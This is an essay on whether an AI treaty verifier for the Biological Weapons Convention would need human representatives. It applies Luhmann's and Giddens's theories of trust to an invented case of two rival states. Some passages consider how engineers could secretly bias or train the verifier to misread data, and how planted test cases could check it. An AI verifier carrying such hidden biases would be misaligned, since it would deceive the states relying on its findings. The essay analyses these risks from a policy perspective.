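# Trust in persons and trust in systems: would an AI treaty verifier need human representatives?

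## Trusting people, trusting systems, and the idea of an AI verifier

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans the use of disease as a weapon. He said it would do this by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Sociologists have long distinguished trust in people, which rests on what those people have shown of themselves, from trust in systems, such as money, medicine or air traffic control, whose workings people cannot check and whose staff they have mostly never met. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann and the British sociologist Anthony Giddens gave the main accounts of trust in systems, and Giddens argued that people keep or lose this trust largely when they meet a system's human representatives.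 An AI that judged whether rival states were keeping a treaty would be an unusual system of this kind, because it might have no human representatives, or only ones who could not retrace how it reached a finding.

### The American proposal

Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. According to the transcript in *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, he blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID-19 pandemic, accused many countries of continuing risky work on man-made pathogens, and offered the AI system as a way to prevent the next disaster. He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. He did not explain what the system would examine, who would run it or what would happen after a finding, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

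Verification lets each party to an arms treaty find out whether the others are keeping it. States declare their holdings and activities, and outsiders compare the declarations with what they can observe by satellite, instrument or visit. Someone then judges whether any mismatch amounts to a breach, and the parties decide how to respond. Much of the value lies in deterrence, because states have less reason to cheat if they expect inspectors to catch them, and less reason to arm as a precaution if they expect inspectors to catch their rivals. Permanent international agencies do this work for nuclear and chemical weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention has a small support unit in Geneva and no inspectors.

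Part of the reason is biology itself. Lucas Fluegel (2025) points out in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the equipment and processes that make a therapy can also make a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme. Fluegel also reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification is impossible. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that states hesitate to admit foreigners to laboratories full of proprietary technology, and that staff can clean a laboratory quickly. If so, an inspection that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there is no weapons programme.

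The rest of the reason is politics. In the 1990s states began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The collapse does not show that the treaty has failed. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from the Geneva meetings, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons have not spread as many commentators feared, and he gives the convention a major part of the credit. This claim is hard to test because nobody can observe the past half-century without the treaty, and a well-hidden programme would look the same as no programme.

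Without a common verifier, each state judges the others' compliance for itself. The US State Department publishes a yearly compliance report. According to The Washington Times (2025), the 2025 edition found that China's military had continued biological and toxin research with potential military uses, and raised concerns about Russia, North Korea and Iran. A state with a grievance can call for consultations under Article V of the convention, as Russia did in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. According to the American account reproduced in Homeland Security Today's *U.S. Refutes Russia’s Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine*, the Russian delegation handed out a draft joint statement with the meeting's conclusions before the United States and Ukraine had begun their presentations. A state can also take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where Russia and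 the United States each hold a veto.

An AI verifier is attractive because, if neither side could instruct it during a dispute, the parties would have something to argue about other than each other's good faith. But whoever built and trained it could have biased it long before the dispute began, so suspicion may just shift to how it was made.

### What became of it

The first reactions were warmer than the convention's history would suggest. Russia called the idea "brilliant", and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, welcomed it as timely. Fluegel thought the speech mattered mainly as a political opening from a government that had long resisted verification, and reported that no specialist saw a way for AI tools alone to fill the gap.

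The American government's one public elaboration came on 15 December 2025, at an event in Geneva alongside the convention's annual meeting. Its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), presented AI as a possible aid to implementing, verifying and enforcing the treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, said AI could help states to fill in the convention's yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, investigate outbreaks and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He turned to verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it with AI. The Trench reports that a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would prepare AI for verification, ensure that it worked and keep confidence in it from eroding, and that the officials sidestepped the questions.

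As far as the public record shows, the diplomacy has since continued without the AI system. In 2022 states set up a working group on strengthening the convention, which decides by consensus and has compliance and verification among its seven topics. By December 2025 its draft report included a proposal for a new open-ended group to develop verification measures, possibly legally binding ones. At the August 2026 session the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding". The only working paper before the session when it opened came from Iran and concerned attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. The session closed on 21 August with a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

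According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), five negotiating days remain. The group meets for the last time on 7–11 December 2026 and reports to a review conference in 2027. By mid-August, states had provisionally accepted about nine-tenths of the draft text, but that acceptance isn't binding unless they adopt the whole text, which any delegation can block because adoption requires consensus.

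Trump returned to the General Assembly in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) listed the main subjects of his speech, including Iran, Ukraine and AI. Biological weapons were not on the list, though a short list could easily omit a passing remark. The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully* reported that he insisted the United States would not join global regulation of AI and called such proposals a "globalist scheme".

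### Two meanings of "AI verification"

That refusal does not contradict the 2025 proposal, because they concern different things. An AI can do the verifying, for example by examining evidence about laboratories to help states judge whether a government is keeping a promise about biology. States can also make promises about AI, which someone then has to verify. The phrase "AI verification" covers both, which causes much confusion.

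Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, define AI verification as determining whether countries' AI systems comply with treaty obligations. They propose ways to do this for military machines such as drones. Inspectors could check that no AI controls the subsystems that release a weapon, look for AI chips, or store a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved software so that later changes show up. Human inspectors could do all of this with ordinary tools. Proposals to restrict the use of AI for making biological weapons are also about rules for AI, although they mention the same weapons as Trump's speech. James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement of that kind as disconnected from reality. Even if he is right, that is little evidence about whether an AI could help police the existing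 treaty.

"AI verifier" here means an AI system whose findings states use to judge whether a state is keeping an agreement, whatever the agreement is about. In principle, an AI verifier could police a treaty on AI, making it both an AI that verifies and a verifier of AI. Accepting its verdicts would pose much the same problem as it would under a treaty on biology.

### An invented case: Aldova and Brenia

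No AI verifier of this kind is in service, so the example here is fictional. Aldova and Brenia are rival states with a history of accusing each other of secret weapons work. They have signed a treaty that bans biological weapons and agreed that a joint commission will run an AI verifier. The system takes in shipping records, laboratory records and satellite images from both countries, and reports suspected breaches to both governments.

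The system reports Brenia for a suspected breach. A vaccine plant has imported more fermentation tanks than its declared output requires, a nearby laboratory has stopped publishing, and satellite images show a new fence and new ventilation equipment. The system puts the probability of a breach at 85 per cent. Brenia replies that the plant is expanding to deal with a livestock disease and that the fence is there to stop thieves.

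The elements of the invented case are realistic. Portside carried an article describing how monitors could use AI to look for suspicious signals in trade data, scientific papers and satellite imagery, and Georgetown Security Studies Review gives a sudden change in purchasing and an abrupt fall in publications as examples of what an AI could flag. But the invented verifier has a larger role than the Review's contributor recommends. The contributor wants AI to supply leads for human analysts and never to act as "an automated arbiter", partly on the ground that states are unlikely to accept "black box" judgements of their compliance. The case uses the commission's 85 per cent because it is close to such a judgement.

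### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform. A driver relies on a bridge, and Aldova's generals might rely on the verifier in the same way, by leaving vaccines in storage as long as it reports nothing. Most philosophers think trust involves more than this. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that someone we trust can betray us, whereas when we merely rely on something and it fails, we are at most disappointed that our prediction was wrong. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours set their day by his regular walks. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

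By that test, it is doubtful that anyone can trust an AI verifier, as opposed to relying on it. It is possible to trust the engineers who trained it, the commission that runs it and the officials who feed it records, because they can betray Aldova, for instance by quietly teaching the system to overlook one kind of laboratory. Sociologists use "trust" more loosely, and their "trust in systems" includes much that Baier would call reliance. The looser usage is harmless for most purposes, but the distinction matters when someone asks who is to blame for a wrong verdict.

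A person or system is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. People might ignore an accurate verifier because its makers were American, or accept a poor one because a well-liked scientist presented it. A trustworthy AI verifier would at least have to catch most real breaches, raise few false alarms, treat both states alike and resist sabotage. Each of these is difficult. Georgetown Security Studies Review warns that a system trained on open data would flag countries that publish a lot and neglect those that publish little, and that a state or a private group could feed it false sources. A system "that everyone can trust" might therefore mean one that deserves trust or one that people do trust.

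### Who would have to accept a verdict

"Everyone", in the case of Brenia's vaccine plant, would be several audiences with very different means of checking.

The technical agencies on each side (intelligence analysts, weapons laboratories, public health institutes) can check the most. Aldova's analysts can compare the finding with their own satellite pictures, run the system again on the same records, and test it on planted cases whose answers they know. They could establish that it usually gets such cases right. Establishing why it gave 85 per cent in this one would be much harder, because large AI models are still difficult to interpret, even for the people who train them. Not every state has such an agency. NTI's staff observe that many delegations to the convention have limited personnel and resources, so a smaller member of a wider treaty might have to rely on someone else's check.

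Negotiators are well placed to examine the rules around the verifier, including who operates it, which records it receives and what rights an accused state has. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a procedure for AI-raised concerns: notice to the state, explicit reasoning, time for a written reply, and then consultations under Article V. A diplomat can see whether the commission followed such steps without understanding machine learning, but has to learn from the agencies whether the system is accurate.

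Leaders have the least time. Brenia's president or Aldova's prime minister would probably get a one-page summary and a few minutes with an adviser, and would judge the adviser as much as the finding. Legislatures have more time but less access. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty. Few of them could test the system themselves, but their committees can test witnesses by questioning them at hearings.

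Members of the public can check almost nothing. Even the raw material is mostly closed to them. In the latest count that Georgetown Security Studies Review cites, 74 of the 113 states that submitted declarations under the convention restricted theirs. Citizens can, however, observe conduct, such as who announces the finding, whether that person has misled them before, and whether experts from the other side concede anything.

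Brenia's government can also check the verdict, and it has the best evidence. It presumably knows what goes on in its own plant, unless its army is hiding something from it. If the accusation is false, the government learns for certain that the verifier made a mistake. But it cannot pass that knowledge on, because a guilty government would issue the same denial, and Brenia is the party Aldova has most reason to disbelieve.

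Most of these audiences, then, could not judge the 85 per cent by examining it. They would have to rely on something else, and in ordinary life people very often rely on a person, such as a doctor, an inspector, or an official who answers questions and has a reputation to lose. Would the commission's AI verifier need human representatives to speak for it before Aldova and Brenia accepted its findings? If it had them, what could they truthfully say about a system whose reasoning they could not fully follow themselves?

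## Luhmann on personal trust, system trust and confidence

The prime minister of Aldova has a one-page summary of the verdict on Brenia's vaccine plant and no means of checking it. Niklas Luhmann thought that people in modern societies constantly face this predicament, and in 1968 he published a short book about how they cope, *Vertrauen* (German for "trust"). It was published in English in 1979 with a later book of his on power. Christian Morgner and Michael King edited a revised translation, *Trust and Power* (2017), and stress in their introduction that Luhmann described processes in his own vocabulary and did not offer causal explanations that a researcher could test. His distinctions are therefore not findings, but they are useful if they separate cases that turn out differently. For a treaty verifier, the most important difference is how people respond when it fails.

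### Trust as a way of reducing complexity

Luhmann began with the fact that the future holds far more possibilities than can ever come about, a surplus he called "complexity". Brenia might work on anthrax, or on plague, or on nothing, in any of several hundred laboratories, this year or in ten years' time. An Aldovan cabinet that gave every possibility equal weight could never settle a budget. It can narrow the possibilities by prediction, collecting evidence and dismissing whatever looks unlikely. But the American sociologists Lewis and Weigert (1985), restating Luhmann's argument in *Trust as a Social Reality*, point out that nobody has the time or resources to do this for everything. Where people cannot rely on prediction, they rely on trust. They behave as though certain possible futures will not happen, although the evidence has not excluded them, as Aldova does when it leaves its vaccines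 in storage.

If Aldova distrusts, it also has fewer possibilities to consider, since it assumes the worst, vaccinates its soldiers and sends spies. According to Frederiksen's encyclopedia entry *Trust* (2017), Luhmann considered distrust less efficient than trust because people who distrust have to keep investigating and calculating. However, Lewis and Weigert cite political scientists who think that democracies need citizens to distrust whoever holds office. States that did not distrust each other would not need a verifier.

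Trust needs some information to start from. The German sociologist Georg Simmel, writing at the start of the twentieth century, had placed it between knowledge and ignorance, because a person who knew everything would not need it and a person who knew nothing could only gamble. Luhmann called the step beyond the evidence "overdrawing", as on a bank account. Lewis and Weigert mention that the parties to nuclear arms talks build up an unusually large stock of knowledge about each other, but on their account even these parties still have to take the step. If the AI verifier had judged 190 of 200 planted cases correctly, Aldova would have good grounds for expecting it to be right about the vaccine plant, but Aldova would still be overdrawing if it treated the verdict as settled.

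### How trust in a person grows

Trust between two people starts with self-presentation. Whatever people do in front of others, intentionally or not, reveals something about their motives and character, and the others draw conclusions from it. Strangers in a modern society often lack the shared background that would make this easy, so they proceed gradually. One takes a small risk, watches how the other responds, and then takes a slightly larger one.

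Before the treaty, an Aldovan epidemiologist might privately tell a Brenian colleague about an embarrassing accident in her laboratory. He keeps it to himself, and six months later he tells her about an accident in his own. Each learns a lot about the other because neither had to do this. A delegate who reads out his instructions shows what his government wants but very little of himself. The exchange also creates obligations. Nobody can demand trust, as Frederiksen notes, but people who have received it feel some duty to honour and return it. Lewis and Weigert add that both sides expect a betrayal to hurt, which protects the relationship even when one of them could profit from breaking it.

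The method takes years of small steps, which one proven lie can undo. The epidemiologist can know perhaps a dozen Brenians this well, and when she retires her successor has to start again.

### Relying on money, truth and legitimate power

Large societies therefore need a kind of trust that works between strangers. People buy an appliance from a salesperson they have never met because a company's warranty covers it, and sell a house to a stranger because the state will enforce the contract. These are Lewis and Weigert's examples of what Luhmann called system trust.

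The standard cases of system trust are money, truth and legitimate power. A shopkeeper takes a banknote without asking how the customer got it. A doctor prescribes a drug based on a trial she has not repeated. A taxpayer obeys a law without knowing who drafted it. In each case specialists do the complicated work out of sight, and other people only have to judge whether the results are reliable. Frederiksen describes systems as reducing complexity in this way, by taking it inside themselves and hiding it.

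Belief in controls partly replaces acquaintance with a person. The doctor assumes that someone reviewed the trial and that a reviewer who took bribes would lose his post. On Luhmann's account, people who trust a system also trust its internal checks, which they have usually not inspected either. Lewis and Weigert explain that system trust depends instead on the appearance that "everything seems in proper order". For the AI verifier, the controls might include outside audits, a log of everyone who touched the software, and a rule that neither government can alter it alone. Aldova's legislators would probably rely on these much more than on anything they knew about the model. But a commission can produce orderly paperwork more easily than good controls, and a legislator may not be able to tell whether the paperwork reflects good controls.

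Luhmann also gave a chapter to what he called "trust in trust", in which each person goes beyond the evidence partly because he or she assumes that others are doing so too. For example, a shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects her suppliers to accept it from her, and the note would be worthless if everyone stopped expecting this. An AI verifier would depend on such expectations up to a point. If each government expects the other to treat verdicts as settling a dispute, verdicts will tend to settle disputes, and Aldova can stand down without fearing that it alone has done so. But although general acceptance makes a banknote good, it cannot make a verdict correct, because whether Brenia's plant is making a weapon does not depend on what anybody believes. And if each government accepts the verifier mainly because the other does, a third country can learn almost nothing about the verifier's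 accuracy from their agreement.

System trust is quicker than personal trust and reaches much further. Morgner (2013) also argues in *Trust and Confidence* that it is sturdier, that people build it from continuing feedback about whether the system works, and that it can survive individual disappointments. For example, someone who is given a forged banknote does not stop trusting money.

System trust is harder to control than personal trust. Morgner asks what signs would show that the economy or the political system had stopped working well, and why anyone should trust those signs. System trust also mostly lacks an emotional bond, so there is nobody whose shame or loyalty would restrain a betrayal. The American sociologist Bernard Barber (1983) separated three expectations: that the natural and moral order will continue, that people in a role are technically competent, and that they will put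 the interests of others before their own where duty demands it. If Aldova relies on an AI verifier instead of a Brenian scientist's word, it may gain a great deal of competence, but it can expect duty, or fear betrayal, only from the commission and the engineers. Luhmann complained that Barber had listed what people expect without explaining how they come to expect it.

### Confidence and trust

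Luhmann returned to the subject in 1988, in the essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (reissued in 2000). There he distinguishes expectations by whether the person who holds them sees an alternative to them, rather than by whether they concern a person or a system, as he had in the book.

Confidence is the normal case. People expect that politicians will try to avoid war, and that a passing car will not leave the road and hit them on a Sunday walk. They do not consider alternatives, partly because disappointment is rare and partly because they would not know what else to do. Trust requires a choice made at one's own risk, such as buying a used car or leaving a new babysitter alone in the flat. The buyer could have declined and gone without a car. Luhmann adds that the possible damage must be greater than the advantage sought, since otherwise going ahead would be a simple calculation. Aldova's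 decision to leave the vaccines in storage meets this condition, because it saves some money and trouble but risks an epidemic if the verifier has missed a weapon.

Confidence and trust differ in how people respond to disappointment. A walker injured by a car blames the driver, while a man who ends up with a bad car has to consider that he chose it, and may regret the choice. The difference depends on whether people think their own decision made the disappointment possible, not on how likely it was. Two people can therefore do the same thing with different attitudes. One patient goes to the doctor because that is what ill people do, and has confidence in medicine. Another hesitates, weighs the danger of a bad doctor against the danger of staying at home, and decides to trust the doctor.

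Morgner notes that Luhmann later used "confidence" where he had earlier used "system trust". The terms do not match exactly. Everyone who takes part in an economy needs confidence in money, but Luhmann says that people need trust to save it or to invest it in one thing rather than another. In the book, all of this would have counted as system trust.

Because the distinction depends on perceived alternatives, an attitude changes from confidence to trust, or back, when those alternatives change. Luhmann says elections can turn confidence in a government into trust, at least if your party wins. When voters conclude that voting changes nothing, their trust becomes confidence again. He concluded that participation in large systems such as the economy or politics "requires confidence, but not trust". People who dislike the economy, for example, can complain about it but cannot opt out.

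A page later he says that such systems need trust as well, because they need people to take optional risks, such as investing in new factories. In his example, wealthy Brazilians put their money into superfluous apartment buildings for other wealthy Brazilians instead of into industry. He sees a vicious circle in which investors hold back, everyone then has less reason for confidence in the economy, and the next investor is even more cautious. Luhmann gives no figures for this example, and he writes that a conceptual distinction "is not yet an empirical theory".

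A similar circle could plausibly affect an AI verifier. If Aldova doubted the commission and held back its more sensitive laboratory records, the system would have less data and make more mistakes, and Brenia would then hold back more of its own records. Luhmann thought that outside conditions could interrupt the circle, such as a legal system that protects property even when politicians want to seize it. For the verifier, one such condition might be enforceable limits on who may see the records.

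He also noticed that people who think badly of bureaucracies and big companies often speak well of their own bank or doctor. He suggested that building trust in small settings may therefore protect a system from a wider loss of confidence. Luhmann gave this idea only one sentence. Giddens, who rejected Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence, made such encounters central to his own account. Luhmann's evidence is ambiguous. If people can think highly of their doctor and badly of state medicine, then the good doctor has not repaired their view of the system. She may still keep them coming to the surgery, which could be enough to protect a system that needs patients to turn up.

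### Who gets the blame for a wrong verdict

Suppose the treaty lets Aldova and Brenia drop the AI verifier on six months' notice and go back to human inspectors. A government that keeps it does so by choice, so in Luhmann's later sense it has to trust the verifier. Then the verifier clears a Brenian plant that was producing anthrax. Aldova has left its vaccines in storage, and people die. The opposition asks the prime minister why she relied on a machine when she could have kept the inspectors. She can blame Brenia for cheating and the engineers for their mistakes, but she also has to answer for her own decision, and the obvious remedy is to reverse it by giving notice. A false accusation would put Brenia's ministers in much the same position. They would be furious with the commission and would also regret having signed.

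Now suppose that neither state can leave, because larger powers have made trade in medical goods conditional on accepting the verifier. Aldova has no decision to make, and can only have confidence in the verifier or lack it. After the same missed breach, the prime minister blames the commission, the engineers and the powers that forced the system on her, and her voters may well agree. Since she cannot leave, Aldova stops believing in the treaty but stays in it, enlarges its own intelligence service and quietly vaccinates its army. Luhmann expected people who lose confidence to become alienated and then retreat into smaller worlds of their own, and this would be a diplomatic version of that. It would also be hard to spot, because Aldova would still be a member and would not have told everyone, as a state giving notice does, that the verifier had failed.

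Real cases would mostly fall between the two. The Biological Weapons Convention allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but a state that withdrew just after an accusation would look guilty. Brenia might therefore have a right to withdraw that it could not use in practice. People in the same country could also be in different positions. Aldova's cabinet chose the verifier, while its citizens have to live with it unless the issue decides an election. And since ministers are blamed for what people think they chose, they have a motive to describe even a free choice as forced.

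The kind of error probably matters too. Morgner expects confidence to absorb single disappointments, but Luhmann warned that it can collapse suddenly after a symbolic event, such as the discovery that scientists had falsified data to publish spectacular results. The two claims are compatible if fraud changes how people see a system and ordinary mistakes don't. Brenia might tolerate a verifier that had misread an order for fermentation tanks, but it would be much less likely to tolerate one that an Aldovan engineer had secretly trained to misread such orders.

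### Whether a state can test an AI verifier

Luhmann wrote about social systems, not machines. There is some precedent for extending his ideas to computing: the computer scientist Thomborson, in *Axiomatic and Behavioural Trust*, tried to align security engineers' notion of trust with the theories of Luhmann, Barber, and Lewis and Weigert. But it is not obvious that an AI verifier is the same kind of system as money or law.

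Morgner argued in 2008, as Kroeger reports in *Trusting organizations* (2012), that organisations are "addressable" and whole social systems are not. People can attribute an act to an organisation, complain to it and see how it responds. They can therefore make their trust conditional and check, each time they deal with the organisation, whether it deserved that trust. No one can do this with the economy or even, as Morgner puts it, write it a letter. He suggests that the financial crisis of 2008 shows the difference. Events at a number of banks undermined trust in banks, especially among the banks themselves, but confidence in the economy did not collapse. Kroeger concludes that trust in an organisation lies between trust in a person and trust in a system. It lacks the automatic quality of system trust because people compare organisations and choose among them.

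By this criterion, Aldova and Brenia's verifier looks much more like an organisation. The commission has a name, a budget and an office where Brenia can lodge a protest, and Aldova can threaten to withhold its contribution. The software is in some ways easier to test than any organisation, since analysts can run thousands of planted cases overnight, whereas human inspectors would soon notice that they were being tested.

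However, repeated dealings with the software would teach Aldova less than repeated dealings with a bank. An engineer can replace the model between verdicts, so a good record may belong to a version no longer in use. The people who invent the planted cases also have to guess how a cheat would behave, and Brenia's army may have thought of something else. Feedback would be scarcer too. A shopkeeper finds out every day whether money still works, but Aldova might not learn for decades whether the vaccine plant was innocent, and quiet years in the meantime would be weak evidence. The verifier would therefore lack much of the daily confirmation that makes system trust easy to acquire. The commission could supply some of it by mixing planted cases into the verifier's ordinary work every month and publishing the score.

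Another question is whether the AI or the commission has the address. Aldova could write to an AI verifier that understood ordinary language, and it would probably answer. Morgner treats an address as something people construct when they attribute acts to someone, so diplomats might give the AI one if they slipped into saying that it had accused Brenia. But if the accusation proved false, the commission could lose its director and its funding, while the software would have nothing to lose. A government that wanted to make its trust conditional would therefore have to set its conditions for the commission. This leaves open whether the commission would need people to speak for it.

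The comparison with an organisation could also stop holding. If the verifier did well for ten years, parties to other treaties might adopt it, and insurers and export licensing offices might begin to ask for its findings. Refusing it would then be about as practical as refusing to use money, and a new government in Aldova would inherit it without having chosen it. States would have moved from trust to confidence without anyone deciding to. States that want to set terms, such as the right to run their own tests or to see the change log, will have the most leverage while they can still refuse.

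## Giddens on access points and facework

Giddens's theory centers on the small-scale encounters that Luhmann mentioned only in passing. In *The Consequences of Modernity*, Giddens (1990) argued that people come to rely on institutions they cannot inspect in large part through meetings with the people who work for them. He called the book an extended essay, and he supported its claims with everyday examples, not measurements.

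### How relations left the village

Giddens argued that before the modern period, most people dealt mainly with others in the same place. Even the time of day was local, since people told it by the sun or by some regular event nearby. Standard clocks and calendars then let people who would never meet coordinate what they did. A railway timetable, for example, lets thousands of strangers arrange to be on the right platform. Giddens called the resulting change disembedding, the "lifting out" of social relations from local settings and their reorganisation across long distances and periods of time.

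Symbolic tokens, which people can pass around without regard to who holds them, bring about some of this lifting. Money is the only one Giddens discussed at length. A buyer in Aldova can pay a seller in Brenia she has never met, and can delay the payment for a year. Luhmann had classed power with money, but Giddens declined to treat it as a symbolic token. He saw power as a feature of social action in general, whereas money is a specific device.

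Expert systems, in Giddens's sense, are organised bodies of technical or professional knowledge that shape people's surroundings, not the computer programs of the same name. Giddens observed that he relied on them even at home, where he climbed the stairs without fear although he knew very little about how architects and builders work. When he went out, he relied on whoever had designed his car, the road and the traffic lights. He wrote that his faith was less in these people than in the knowledge they had applied. He had reason for this faith, because houses mostly stay up and agencies license machines and watch over manufacturers, but he could not fully check the knowledge for himself.

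Giddens used the term "abstract systems" for both symbolic tokens and expert systems. Aldova and Brenia's AI verifier would be part of an expert system that also included the commission, the engineers and the auditors.

### Trust without a decision

Giddens defined trust as confidence in the reliability of a person or system, with regard to particular outcomes. This confidence expresses a kind of faith, either in a person's "probity or love" or in "the correctness of abstract principles", which means technical knowledge that the truster lacks. An Aldovan minister who trusts her adviser believes that he is honest. If she trusts her country's radar, she believes that the physics behind it is right. Technicians have to maintain the radar, but on Giddens's account trust in them concerns whether the system is working properly, not whether its principles are sound.

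Giddens distinguished this faith from what Simmel called weak inductive knowledge, which is what a farmer relies on when he sows a field because it bore grain last year. Most people have some evidence of this kind about banks and aeroplanes. Giddens agreed with Luhmann that trust goes beyond the evidence, and concluded that "all trust is in a certain sense blind trust". Nobody would need to trust a system whose workings they fully understood. Better methods of interpreting AI models would therefore reduce the need to trust an AI verifier, but only for people who could follow the interpretation.

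Luhmann had reserved the word "trust" for cases where people see an alternative and reject it. Giddens thought this too narrow, because trust is usually a continuous state rather than a series of decisions. Someone who has flown a hundred times does not consider taking the train each time. Giddens also rejected Luhmann's claim that people who refrain from acting run no risk. Doing nothing is often risky, people can run a risk without knowing it, and some risks, such as nuclear war, are unavoidable. He therefore treated trust as one type of confidence rather than its opposite.

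The point about inaction applies strongly to treaties. If Aldova refuses the AI verifier, Brenia's laboratories are still there, and Aldova has to deal with them in some other way. Luhmann's distinction still helps explain whom people blame when a system fails, but Giddens's broader term is more useful for asking about representatives, because it covers people who never chose a system but still meet its staff.

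### Faceless and facework commitments

People can have faith in an abstract system without knowing anyone in it, which Giddens called a faceless commitment. Facework commitments are trust relations that people sustain or express in each other's physical presence. Even strangers on a pavement do a little facework when they glance at each other and then look away, which acknowledges the other person and shows that no attack is coming. The sociologist Erving Goffman called this "civil inattention". He noted that some white people in the southern United States had refused it to black people and given them a "hate stare" instead.

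Re-embedding is Giddens's term for tying a distant relation back to particular places and times, however briefly. It happens at access points, among other places, where outsiders meet people who represent an abstract system or are in some way responsible for it. Medical consultations and flights are both access points. People can rely on some systems without such meetings, but Giddens thought most systems involve them.

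Giddens gave meetings at access points unusual weight because nobody can opt out of abstract systems completely. A medieval villager could ignore the priest and get on with the day's work, but a modern city dweller cannot ignore everything that engineers, doctors and bankers do. If people can neither check a system nor escape it, meeting someone from it is one of their few chances to learn about it directly. Over years, some of these relations become something like friendship, as with a family doctor. Where meetings are rare, representatives have to display their credentials more carefully. A treaty commission could expect to meet most politicians only rarely.

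Insiders need to meet as well. Giddens borrowed the sociologist Deirdre Boden's observation that academics cross continents to read fifteen-minute papers because they want to see their colleagues and update their opinions of them. The Aldovan and Brenian scientists on the joint commission would probably want to meet for the same reason. But most citizens would see the commission's staff only on a screen, which is not facework in Giddens's sense. He treated media coverage as a separate influence on trust.

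### A passenger and a cabin crew

Giddens thought that a representative's manner matters most where the danger is obvious, as it is on a flight. A passenger can't tell whether the mechanics did their work properly, whether the pilot slept well or whether the theory behind the wings is correct, but she knows that aeroplanes sometimes crash.

An airline passenger can observe the crew. A steward smiles while he points out the exits, and he goes on pouring coffee when the plane starts to shake. Giddens called this side of a representative's conduct demeanour, and put it in the same class as a judge's gravity and a doctor's solemn manner. He thought that everyone present understands it as reassurance about both the steward himself and the knowledge and skills behind the flight, to which the passenger has no access. The steward seems competent and would presumably look worried if something were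 wrong. The passenger can form some opinion of him by watching him, but she can only infer that the engines and the air traffic control are in order too.

The frightened passenger still relies on the system. She would have boarded with a different crew, and a charming steward should not persuade her to fly with an airline that had stopped servicing its engines. The crew matter because they remind her that fallible people operate the system. They can also notice that she is frightened and respond to her. Giddens remarked that impersonal principles "answer back" only statistically when they fail to deliver, as when an airline quotes its accident rate.

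Giddens thought the crew's calm was probably as important in reassuring passengers as any number of safety statistics. He gave no evidence for this, though later researchers, some of whom defined facework differently, tried to measure how meeting a system's representatives affects opinions of it. Passengers can be reassured without being well informed, and the steward cannot inspect the engines any more than they can. His calm is still weak evidence that the plane is safe, since he has flown often enough to recognise an odd noise and would go down with the plane himself. A scientist who presented the 85 per cent finding to Aldova's parliament would be in much the same position as the steward if she could not retrace how the software reached it.

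### Why experts close the backstage

Goffman called what an audience sees the frontstage, and what performers keep from it the backstage. In a restaurant, the dining room is frontstage and the kitchen is backstage, and waiters often behave differently in each. Giddens claimed that representatives of abstract systems almost always keep frontstage and backstage strictly apart, and he gave several reasons.

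One reason experts do some of their work out of public view is practical, because surgeons need a special room and cannot concentrate in front of spectators. Another is that a doctor can misread a scan even when the medicine is sound, and representatives prefer outsiders not to dwell on the difference between the expertise and the expert. Giddens wrote that patients would be less likely to trust hospital staff so implicitly if they knew about every mistake on the wards and the operating table. Luck also plays a part in even the most practised work, and experts assume that people feel safer if they do not see how often it does.

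These reasons do not justify concealment equally well. Keeping visitors out of an operating theatre protects the patient, but hiding a surgeon's record of errors protects the surgeon and leaves some patients with a surgeon they would otherwise have avoided. If patients trust a hospital only because they have not seen its mistakes, their trust is weak evidence that the hospital deserves it. Giddens acknowledged that experts often take risks on behalf of clients while concealing the risks or "fudging over" them, but he was explaining how reassurance works and did not set out when it would be honest.

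Giddens thought that people lose more faith when they learn that experts had not realised how great a danger was than when they learn that experts had hidden it. People who discover that a doctor hid a known risk may conclude that he is dishonest, but if no doctor knew of the risk, they may begin to doubt medical knowledge in general. One of Giddens's examples of shifting expert advice is the artificial sweetener cyclamate. American regulators classed it as safe, then banned it from food after research found that rats given large doses were prone to certain cancers.

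In a hospital, someone usually knows, or could find out, what happened behind the closed door. With an AI verifier, part of the backstage may be hidden even from the staff. If the commission's engineers cannot trace why their model gave a figure of 85 per cent, letting Brenia's inspectors in would not reveal the reason.

### Goffman's face-work

Giddens took civil inattention and the two stages from Goffman, but his "facework" means something different from Goffman's "face-work" in the 1955 essay *On Face-Work*. By "face", Goffman meant roughly the good standing that a person claims in an encounter. Face-work is what people do to protect their own and one another's standing. For example, guests pretend not to notice that their host has forgotten a name, or someone apologises for a clumsy remark and is told that it does not matter. Face-work need not involve any larger system.

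Suppose a scientist is presenting to the commission and a Brenian delegate misreads a figure. If she corrects the error so lightly that nobody is embarrassed, she is doing face-work in Goffman's sense. If she then answers a hostile question about false alarms so steadily that the delegates think better of the verifier, she is doing facework in Giddens's sense. The same conduct can be both kinds, but the two can also conflict. An expert who admits a mistake loses some standing for the moment, but may keep people's trust by admitting it.

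### How access points fail

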